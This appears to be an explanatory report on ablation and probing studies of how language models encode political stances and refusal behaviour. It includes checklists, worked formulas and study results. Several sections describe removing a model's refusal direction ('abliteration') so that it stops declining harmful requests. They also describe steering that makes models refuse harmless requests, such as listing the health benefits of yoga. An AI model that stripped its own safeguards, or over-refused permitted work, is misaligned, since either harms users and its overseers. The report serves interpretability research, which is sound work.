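# What ablation studies show about how language models represent political and moral stances

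## What a trained stance is and how it is measured

In an ablation study, researchers remove one part of a system and record what changes. They use this method on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out which internal components produce a given behaviour. In the best-known result, which Ko recounts in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), removing a single component stops many chat models from declining requests. Training also gives models political and moral stances, but researchers don't yet know whether models store these just as compactly or mixed in with their knowledge of the world. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and edit, and mostly from small ones with 1 to 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The findings may not apply to the much larger commercial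 models.

This report defines a stance by behaviour, as the side a model takes by default on a contested political or moral question. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, similarly use "ideology" to mean regular patterns in the positions a model expresses, without claiming that the model believes anything. Political scientists likewise infer legislators' ideology from their roll-call votes.

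### Hidden states, directions and probes

When a language model processes the sentence "The government should raise the minimum wage," it first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the numbers to compute an update and adds it to them, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The list for one token after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

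A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Some directions track things people have names for. The score *s* = *h* · *w* measures how far a hidden state *h* points along a direction *w*. It is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries.

Researchers often find directions with a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight for each number in the hidden state. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed text by members of Congress, with each member's party as the label. The weights define a partisan direction. Text about raising the minimum wage would presumably score toward its Democratic end.

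A probe's accuracy on the prompts it was trained on is weak evidence of what a model represents. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes on 48 prompts, half about topics that the Chinese government censors and half about matched harmless ones. The probes separated the two halves perfectly in all nine models. But in Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a probe that separated food from technology did just as well, and so did one trained on randomly shuffled labels, because a classifier can fit any labels when it has only 48 examples in 4,096 dimensions. In a more informative test, Frank trained the probe on five censored topics and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer of each of eight models was between 94% and 100%, whereas probes trained on shuffled labels score about 50%, or chance, on unseen prompts.

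Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining produces the base model, which learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and keep to certain norms. Its effect is easy to see on political topics. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B the opening words of sentences to complete. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" by claiming it would be a disaster, and it called abortion access a right, as partisan websites might. The post-trained version described Medicare for All neutrally and gave arguments from several perspectives on abortion.

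### Four findings that are easy to confuse

A study that reports a political bias inside a model may have found any of the following, here with the minimum wage as the example:

- Knowledge of the sides. The model can write out the case that a higher minimum wage helps poor workers and the case that it costs jobs.
- Recognition that the topic is sensitive. Its hidden states for a minimum-wage question differ in a regular way from those for a question about cooking a steak.
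- A default side. With no other context, it answers "yes, raise it" more often than "no".
- A rule about whether to answer. It declines, or lists both sides, whichever option it would pick if pressed.

A model can express far more positions than the one it takes by default. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on an economic scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). It scored −2.73 without a role, −7.42 when told to answer as a Marxist, and +6.94 when told to answer as a believer in laissez-faire. A model's answers can also vary widely without explicit political roles. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, tested seven open-weight models with 200,000 invented personas and added no political labels. The answers covered 14% to 35%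 of the political map in the smallest models and up to 49% in the largest.

A model's recognition of a sensitive topic determines very little about how it responds. Frank asked four models in Chinese about Tiananmen Square. The probe detected the sensitive topic perfectly in all four, but one model produced party propaganda, one gave the facts, one made things up and one deflected. Recognition doesn't require Chinese training either, since the probe generalised to new topics about as well in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (99%) as in the Chinese models.

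A model's rule about answering can change while its default side stays the same. Ko tested an "abliterated" Qwen model, one whose weights had been permanently edited to remove or weaken the refusal direction. It no longer refused questions about the 1989 crackdown, but it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. A refusal can also reveal nothing about a model's politics. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of them when given a short German summary, but on only 13% when given the full official text. Aldahoul and colleagues found that several models took sides when asked to answer as a voter but declined when asked to answer "as an LLM".

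### Three hypotheses about where the stance lies

Directional ablation removes each hidden state's component along a chosen direction, so later layers can no longer use that component. The effect depends on how the model represents the stance.

The stance may lie in a few directions, as refusal seems to. If so, removing the right one should take away the model's lean on the minimum wage but leave it able to explain the arguments on both sides. Removing a random direction of the same kind should have almost no effect.

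A stance may instead be spread across a large share of the weights and mixed with factual knowledge. Researchers call this mixing entanglement. It is plausible because a model learns what a minimum wage is from many of the same texts that praise or attack it. Removing one direction would then either change little, because the other weights still carry the stance, or change the stance and damage factual knowledge too. Frank found something like this damage in one of four models after removing the direction that marks politically censored topics. That model substituted wrong historical events, while the other three gave accurate answers.

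Tam argues in *The Neutral Mask* for a third possibility, that post-training adds a thin policy on top of broad knowledge from pretraining. Across 84 prompts, the range of Llama 3.1 8B's partisan scores was less than a quarter as wide after post-training as before. When Tam pushed hidden states along directions tied to partisan rhetoric, the base model's text turned partisan, but the post-trained model's text stayed balanced. If this account is right, the result of an ablation depends on which direction is removed. Removing the direction that carries the policy should bring back the base model's mixture of voices, so the side it takes on the minimum wage would shift with the wording of the prompt. Removing the partisan direction should barely change the default answer, because the policy already keeps partisanship out of the text. The evidence so far covers only one 8-billion-parameter model.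 The probe also came from the post-trained version, so the political meaning of the base model's scores is uncertain, as Tam acknowledges.

The first and third hypotheses overlap, because a thin policy could occupy one direction. They differ on whether removing that direction leaves a model with no particular lean or one with the leans of its pretraining text. It is also quite possible that refusal is compact and partisan lean is not.

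### Forced choices, paired statements and open answers

To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need to measure the default side before and after an ablation. They usually use the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire of 62 statements, each answered on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The test uses fixed weights to convert the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one for economic left versus right and one for libertarian versus authoritarian views. The weights are secret, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed them by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. They found that 18 statements count toward the economic axis, 43 toward the social axis and one toward neither.

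Larger post-trained models mostly score in the left-libertarian quarter, but the score can mislead. A model that always picks the first option on the list gets a social score of +4.36, which looks markedly authoritarian. If testers vary the order of the options to cancel out that habit, the same model scores zero and looks moderate. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scores near the centre, and Debevc and colleagues found that its individual answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction half the time, as random answers would.

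Forced choice also rules out the balanced answer that many models would otherwise give. Tam raises this objection against most of the literature on left-leaning models. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B wrote balanced text on all 84 of Tam's prompts. When Aldahoul and colleagues made the 70-billion-parameter version choose "support" or "oppose" on survey questions, its answers were close to those of the average strong Democrat. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but the two results are compatible, since a model can write an even-handed essay on the minimum wage and still answer "yes" when it can only say yes or no.

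A finer method reads the model's probabilities directly. Ko adds up the probability of all first tokens that begin a "yes" answer (*m*<sub>yes</sub>) and of all that begin a "no" answer (*m*<sub>no</sub>), and computes

P(yes) = *m*<sub>yes</sub> / (*m*<sub>yes</sub> + *m*<sub>no</sub>).

Each statement is paired with an opposing one. A pair's score is P(yes) for one statement minus P(yes) for the other, and the average over pairs lies between −1 and +1.

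The pairing guards against acquiescence, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) defines, following survey research on humans, as a tendency to endorse any assertion regardless of its content. Suppose a model gives "The minimum wage should rise" a P(yes) of 0.80 and "The minimum wage should not rise" 0.60, for a pair score of 0.20. If an edit makes the model more agreeable and raises these to 0.90 and 0.70, anyone tracking only the first statement would report a move to the left, but the pair score would still be 0.20. Ko found a similar pattern in NVIDIA's Bolt model, where abliteration moved the scores by at most 0.06 and mostly raised "yes" on both sides. Where software returns no probabilities, researchers ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Ko drew 20 samples per prompt, and the experiments in *Political Plasticity* (2026) used ten.

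Open answers are closest to ordinary use, which is one reason *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds them to its multiple-choice questions. However, they are harder to score. Frank's AI judges agreed with a human rater on only 54% to 57% of answers under an eight-category scheme, and they reported political evasion two to three times as often. Writing an answer first can also change which option a model then picks. When Debevc and colleagues had Qwen 3 models reason and write an answer before picking an option, their scores were 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than when they chose directly, although only 12 test set-ups per model were strictly comparable.

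### How far wording, language and the asker move the result

A model's answer to a single question can change when the question is reworded. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B answers "no" to one phrasing and "yes" to another with roughly the same meaning. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) reworded the English Political Compass by translating it into German and back in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, and the economic scores of four out of five models moved right by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

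A model's average position changes less than its individual answers when prompts are reworded. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instruction in their survey prompts and measured agreement between the old and new answers with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged about 0.7 across the 33 models that answered most questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes switch between supporting and opposing a motion after a paraphrase, but each model's overall ideological placement stays the same.

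Language has larger effects, at least for some models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored −5.65 on the economic axis in English and −0.87 in French, whereas the newer GPT-5.2 shifted the other way, scoring 1.72 points further left in French. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings among the five models reversed between English and another language, though some of these reversals were between models that had been nearly tied. Independent translations gave much the same pattern, so the official translations don't fully explain it. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, reports a starker case, in which Bolt gave the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic a P(yes) of 0.91 in the Simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China and 0.06 in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan.

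Some other models barely react to a change of language. On Barmettler's referenda, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98% of votes, while a model from the French company Mistral did so on 50%. Across 14 languages, Debevc and colleagues found typical shifts of 0.5 to 0.8 compass points. An ablation that moves a compass score by half a point therefore has no larger effect than a change of language might. Using the same prompts before and after the edit removes part of this problem, but it cannot show that the shift would appear under other prompts.

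The choice of test can change which parties a model appears to agree with. Barmettler also gave models the questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates. Its 75 questions include whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The models' answers agreed most with left-wing parties. On the referenda, eight models voted reliably, and their votes agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. Two of the eight voted "no" on 83% to 94% of proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution about change than ideology. Barmettler concedes that some of the gap between the tests may arise because the questionnaire offered four answer options and the ballots two.

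A model's measured stance can also change with the stated identity of the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six large models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of questions. Adding one phrase in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican lowered this share to 14% to 43%. When the asker was instead a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85% to 93%, partly because it was already high. When the models were asked which answer an asker of unstated identity wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

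A model's "default" stance includes an inference about its audience. An ablation could change only that inference, but researchers using a questionnaire with a single prompt would record the result as a change in the model's politics.

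## How ablation works and what it can prove

Researchers have to find a direction before they can remove it. One common method is a difference of means, in which they run the model on two sets of prompts, average the hidden states for each set at the same layer, and subtract one average from the other. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to find the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Researchers can also train a linear probe and use its weights, as Tam did for the partisan direction. With either method, they divide the result by its length to get a direction *v* of length one.

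The two methods can give different directions from the same data. A difference of means points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. A probe only has to separate the groups, so if several numbers in the hidden state carry the same information, its weights may rely on only one of them.

### The formula and a worked example

Directional ablation subtracts the part of each hidden state *h* that lies along *v*:

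*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

In a toy example, the hidden state is *h* = (2, 3, 1) and the direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The score *h* · *v* is 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 3.6. The formula subtracts 3.6*v* = (2.16, 2.88, 0) and leaves *h*′ = (−0.16, 0.12, 1). The new score along *v* is zero, as it would be for any other prompt. The third number is still 1 because the third number in *v* is 0.

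Some studies multiply the subtracted part by a strength *a*:

*h*′ = *h* − *a*(*h* · *v*)*v*.

Ablating at strength *a* multiplies the score by (1 − *a*), so a strength of 1 removes it entirely. At *a* = 2, the toy score goes from 3.6 to −3.6. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, treat this reflection as a way to switch a concept to its opposite. At *a* = 8, the score becomes −25.2, seven times its original size, and the hidden state becomes (−15.28, −20.04, 1).

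Frank's work on political censorship tested strengths of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 on Qwen3-8B. Even the weakest of these reverses the score, and at 20 the model's text began to lose coherence. A change in behaviour at these strengths shows that pushing the model hard away from "politically sensitive" alters its output, but not how the model would behave without the direction.

### Why zero may not be neutral

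Plain removal can overshoot too. Suppose that, in the toy model, a sensitive prompt scores 3.6 along *v* and its harmless partner scores 2.4. Setting the sensitive prompt's score to zero puts it far below both values instead of making the prompt look harmless.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such interventions on a common scale of dose, where +1 is the prompt's own value, −1 is its partner's value and 0 is the midpoint. Here the midpoint is 3.0 and each prompt lies 0.6 away from it, so a score of zero is a dose of −5. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they set single neurons to zero or to their average over the data. The dose varied from pair to pair and was largest for pairs with little contrast.

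The affine correction of Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, replaces zero with a reference value. If *r* is the average hidden state of a reference group, such as harmless prompts, the formula becomes

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + (*r* · *v*)*v*.

With a reference score of 2.4, the toy hidden state becomes (1.28, 2.04, 1). In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, plain ablation of the refusal direction produced gibberish, but the corrected version produced coherent text. Someone who tried only plain ablation might have concluded that the model needed this direction to write coherently.

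### Erasing a concept with the smallest possible edit

Neither formula guarantees that a concept is gone. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that a concept is hidden from linear classifiers, meaning that none can improve on a constant guess by any of the usual training losses, exactly when all groups have the same average hidden state. Their method, LEACE, equalises these averages while changing the hidden states as little as possible. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, removes whatever still correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a two-way label such as party, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that plain ablation of a difference of means is the special case of LEACE in which the hidden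 states average zero and need no rescaling.

Giving two groups the same average doesn't remove all the information that distinguishes them. Suppose every member of group A scores 0 and the members of group B score −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average 0, yet a random member of B scores below a random member of A two times out of three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that a test based on ranking can therefore still detect a linearly "erased" concept. Information can also survive in nonlinear form, and Belrose and colleagues suspect that removing all of it would damage the model in other ways.

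The choice of erasure method can change where a concept appears to matter. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (no, verb and so on) from BERT, an older language model, one layer at a time. An earlier method, which removes one probe direction after another, deleted 360 dimensions and did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE deleted 17 and did the most harm at layer 11. The smaller edit is better evidence because deleting hundreds of dimensions damages much besides grammar. But it isn't always better for changing behaviour. In preliminary tests, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE gave no better control over refusal and often made control worse.

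### One layer or every layer

If researchers remove a direction at a single layer, later layers can restore it. Each layer computes its update from the whole hidden state and, through a mechanism called attention, from the hidden states of earlier tokens. Suppose a researcher deletes the "politically sensitive" component at layer 10 for a question about Tiananmen Square. The rest of the hidden state still carries information about Tiananmen, so layer 11 may compute the same component again. Arditi and colleagues therefore removed the refusal direction at every layer and every token, although adding it at just one layer was enough to cause refusals.

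Removing *v* at every layer assumes that it represents the same thing throughout the model. Belrose and colleagues avoid this assumption with "concept scrubbing", which fits a separate eraser for each layer. They fit the erasers in order, because an edit at one layer changes the hidden states at all later ones. When they scrubbed part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69, so the increase came from losing the concept. A cruder eraser, which ignores correlations between features, raised the error to 3.24, so a researcher using only that eraser would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

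Other components can also make up for the loss of an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer than before, which made up for part of the loss.

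Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything is being repaired. They argue that some later neurons push against the answer even in the intact model, and push less once the signal they oppose is gone. When they weakened the signal, the responses changed almost linearly, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Of 81 downstream units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these fit their description of neurons that oppose the answer. This is good evidence for true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token, but it may not apply to written political answers. Under either account, removing one component can understate how much it normally contributes.

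### Steering and copying

Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction, *h*′ = *h* + *bv*, so it shifts every hidden state by the same amount, whatever its starting score. If adding a partisan direction makes a model write partisan text, the direction is sufficient to produce such text. But steering can't show that the direction is necessary, because the model may ordinarily take its political stance by some other route. Arditi and colleagues claimed that a direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal, because removing it stopped refusals of harmful requests and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. They were more cautious about what the direction means, and allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

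Researchers can also copy hidden states between paired prompts, a method called activation patching. They might run a model on "The minimum wage should rise" and on "The minimum wage should not rise", copy some hidden states from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes to match the run they came from. The copied values come from a real run, so each is at least a value the model can produce on its own. Results from a single copy can be noisy, and McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts. Like steering, copying mainly tests sufficiency.

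*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how much sufficiency and necessity can differ. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a small sequence model without attention, to classify strings by whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. Copying the hidden state at one late layer restored 97.5% of the difference between the model's scores on two strings, but removing a single probe direction at that depth had almost no effect on the model's performance.

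### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can detect information that plays no part in the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a case in image models that count objects. In the last layers, probes accurately recovered the count from the parts of the hidden states that represent the objects, but swapping those parts between images barely affected the answer. In the middle layers, where probes did poorly, swapping them did change the answer.

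Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the same gap in Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into a weighted sum of many learned directions called features. To remove a set of features, researchers subtract each one's direction *d<sub>i</sub>* multiplied by its activity *f<sub>i</sub>*:

*h*′ = *h* − Σ *f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>*.

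The researchers started from a probe for true and false statements. They ranked the model's features by how closely they align with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer is to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for equally large sets that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random sets. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. So the features that ranked high only on alignment had some influence on the answers, though less than those that ranked high on both lists.

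The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. In one run on 800 statements, ablation changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model had become more likely to answer "False", but no better at distinguishing true statements from false ones. An ablation that makes a model more likely to answer "no" would also shift its political score on any questionnaire whose statements lean toward one political side.

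A probe may also track a different concept from the one it was meant to track. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model learned to tell allies a secret bit and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu trained a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. On conversations with rivals, the probe ranked almost every case backwards, as a probe for the expected answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked every rival case correctly, although it also had about twice as many training examples.

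Political prompt sets can contain the same ambiguity. One of Frank's sets pairs Tiananmen Square with the Kent State shootings in the United States, and Tibet with Western Sahara. In pairs like these, the topics censored in China are also the ones about China, so a direction computed from them may represent either property. Testing on a new censored topic doesn't help, because that topic is about China too. Adding uncensored questions about China would separate the two properties.

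### Why neither a large effect nor a null settles necessity

Jiang argues that if a concept is still present after its direction is removed, neither ruined performance nor unchanged performance shows whether the model needs the concept. In Jiang's example, a model stores a yes-or-no fact *y*, coded as 1 or 0, twice, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*). A probe may rely on the first number alone, with *v* = (1, 0). Ablation then leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a newly trained one can recover *y* from the second number. The model fails its task if later layers use the first number and performs as before if they use the second, even though the fact is still stored in both cases.

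A difference of means works better in this example. The two groups centre on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so *v* is about (0.71, 0.71), and ablation moves both centres to (0, 0). Jiang's objection therefore applies most directly to directions taken from probe weights, including Tam's partisan direction, and less to the refusal direction. Still, ablating a difference of means equalises only the averages used to compute it, at one layer and for one set of prompts.

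Jiang's experiments show how misleading a null result can be. In four-layer models trained on two tracking tasks, removing one probe direction reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction and trained another, until a new probe did no better than chance or 100 directions had been removed. Removing all the collected directions at once reduced above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 3.9%. In one exceptional run, a new probe fell to chance after 23 directions were removed, and the model still solved its task. That null result is convincing because the new probe could no longer recover the information, although the information could have survived in nonlinear form.

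These models are tiny and the tasks are artificial. But Jiang found more redundancy in wider hidden states, and chat models have much wider ones. A null result from removing one political direction from an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

Ablating the wrong layer can also produce a null result, so researchers who ablate only where their probe is most accurate may miss an effect. In Pythia-160M, a small language model that Jiang fine-tuned to track nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

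### Null probes and control directions

Researchers train a null probe on labels that should be irrelevant to their question, to see how well any probe would do. Frank's null probes, trained on food versus technology and on shuffled labels, fitted their training prompts perfectly. Such a fit is almost always possible, because fitting 48 labels with 4,096 adjustable weights means solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns.

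On prompts held out of training, probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, while probes trained on the true labels scored 73% to 100% across eight models. Frank's other test held out whole topics, but it used few prompts. Two of the six topics each had only one censored prompt and one control, so a single mistake on either topic would have halved that topic's score.

Removing control directions tests whether an ablation's effect is specific to the direction being studied. Frank removed directions for sentiment and formality, and a random direction, at six layers in each of five models, and compared the changes in refusal with those from removing the political direction. The contrast is clear in Qwen3-8B, which refused 23.6% of political prompts before any edit. Removing the political direction eliminated refusals, while no control changed the rate by more than 2.8 percentage points.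 DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 4.2% of prompts before any edit, or 2 out of 48, and one control changed that rate by 4.2 points. In Phi-4-mini, a control changed the rate by 8.3 points from a starting rate of 6.3%. Frank concludes that the effect is specific in all five models, but the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini can't show much either way because those models refused so few prompts to begin with.

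A random direction is also a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, a hidden state's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the state's length, so removing it hardly changes anything. Jiang's fairer control uses random directions along which the hidden states vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. Sentiment and formality are useful controls for a similar reason, because hidden states probably vary along them too.

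Small samples can distort the direction itself. Frank estimated a safety direction in Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, and compared it with the political direction. With 8 pairs of prompts, the cosine similarity was 0.83, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With 120 pairs, it fell to 0.06. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

From these tests Frank draws up four levels of evidence:

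1. A probe separates the prompts it was trained on. With few prompts and many dimensions, this is almost guaranteed.
2. The probe works on a category it has never encountered, which suggests that the model represents a general concept.
3. Removing the direction changes behaviour, so the direction has some causal role.
4. The way the model fails shows what else the direction carries. When Qwen3-8B replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, for instance, Frank inferred that its political direction also held factual knowledge.

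Jiang's results and the arithmetic of strength suggest that the third level should be more demanding. A study can reach it even if ablation reverses the concept instead of removing it, or if a new probe would still find the concept afterward. The level should also require separate prompts for choosing the strength and for measuring the effect. In Frank's first Qwen3-8B test, half of the Tiananmen prompts served both purposes. Frank repeated the test with separate prompts and found almost no refusals after ablation, but the model hadn't refused any of those prompts before ablation either, so the repeat could not confirm the effect.

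### A checklist for ablation studies

A claim about where a model stores a political or moral stance is stronger the more of these questions the study can answer with yes:

- Does the probe beat shuffled labels on new topics, and do the prompts separate the concept from others that usually accompany it?
- Did the researchers remove the component, without reversing it or pushing it outside its normal range?
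- Does a newly trained probe fail to find the concept after the ablation?
- Did they try more than one layer, or all layers together?
- Do control directions of similar size, removed at the same strength and layers, have much less effect?
- Did they choose the direction, layer and strength on different prompts from those used to measure the result?
- Does the edited model still write coherently and get its facts right?
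- Does the stance still shift when the researchers score opposing statements as pairs?

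## Refusal: one direction or several

The idea that a trained behaviour can be encoded in a single direction comes largely from work on refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and in each they found a direction whose removal sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Later studies also found that one direction can control refusal, but they found several that can do so, which makes the original result a weaker guide to political and moral stances than it first appears.

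### The 2024 result

Averages taken at different layers and tokens give different directions, so Arditi and colleagues had many candidates for each model. They compared these on 64 further prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They kept the candidate whose removal best suppressed refusal, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it hardly changed replies to harmless prompts. They also excluded the last layers, where a direction might represent only the word that opens a refusal. This procedure finds a direction that works, if the model has one, but it doesn't check whether others would work as well.

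The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give more unsafe answers. Adding it made Gemma 7B refuse even to list three health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

On standard tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, the scores of the largest model in each of the five families changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But the same models lost 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test covers topics close to those that models refuse to discuss, since it includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation.

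They described their work as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to find such directions. One of their results suggests a second route to refusal. When the edited Llama 2 7B received its default safety instructions at the start of a conversation, it still withheld harmful answers to 77% of a separate set of requests, far more often than without those instructions.

### Cones of refusal directions

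Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions differently. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step until removing it suppressed refusal, adding it caused refusal, and removing it left harmless replies alone. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. Each region is a cone, built from *N* directions *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b<sub>N</sub>* at right angles to each other. It contains every mixture

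*r* = λ<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>N</sub>*b<sub>N</sub>*, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

With *b*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) and *b*<sub>2</sub> = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because the negative coefficient on *b*<sub>2</sub> could work against refusal.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest directions were much less effective in cones with more dimensions, especially in small models. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, performance fell markedly beyond four dimensions.

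Optimising the direction also reduced the side effects of ablation. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA before any intervention, 52.8 after ablation of the difference-of-means direction and 56.7 after ablation of the optimised one. Across models, the drop in score was about 40% smaller with the optimised directions. Some of the damage in the 2024 experiments therefore probably came from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusal itself. A poorly chosen direction could likewise make a political stance look more closely tied to knowledge than it is.

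Orthogonal directions may not correspond to separate mechanisms. If *r* · *v* = 0, removing *v* from a hidden state leaves its component along *r* unchanged at that layer. But later layers use the whole hidden state, so removing *v* can still weaken *r* there. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect whichever of the two directions they removed. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the hidden state's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

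When they added this condition to their search, they still found several refusal directions. Each new direction was less effective than those before it, but all did better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together suppressed more refusals, but combining difference-of-means directions from different layers did not. This is the best evidence that the model has several partly separate mechanisms for refusal, though it comes from one small model.

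A search of this kind can also find directions that a model seldom uses. Wollschläger and colleagues checked one of them by looking for text that lowered the model's score along it, and some of the text they found also often stopped refusals. Input can therefore change the score along that direction, but text designed to do this is weak evidence about ordinary prompts. They also acknowledge that training every direction toward the same target answers may have hidden further mechanisms. They had produced those answers with the help of the original difference-of-means direction.

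### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal. Some ask for hate speech or help with a crime. Others leave out necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). The researchers computed a direction for each set in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

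In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to zero. Sampling error doesn't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99.

Adding these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The test set contained 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, steering along any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% in both groups, so the model refused more often without becoming more selective. These figures overstate the similarity between the directions' effects, because strong steering pushes nearly all refusal rates close to 100%. At lower strengths, the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests took effect more gradually. In Qwen, steering along the direction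 for incomplete requests failed to raise the refusal rate, which stayed at about 50%.

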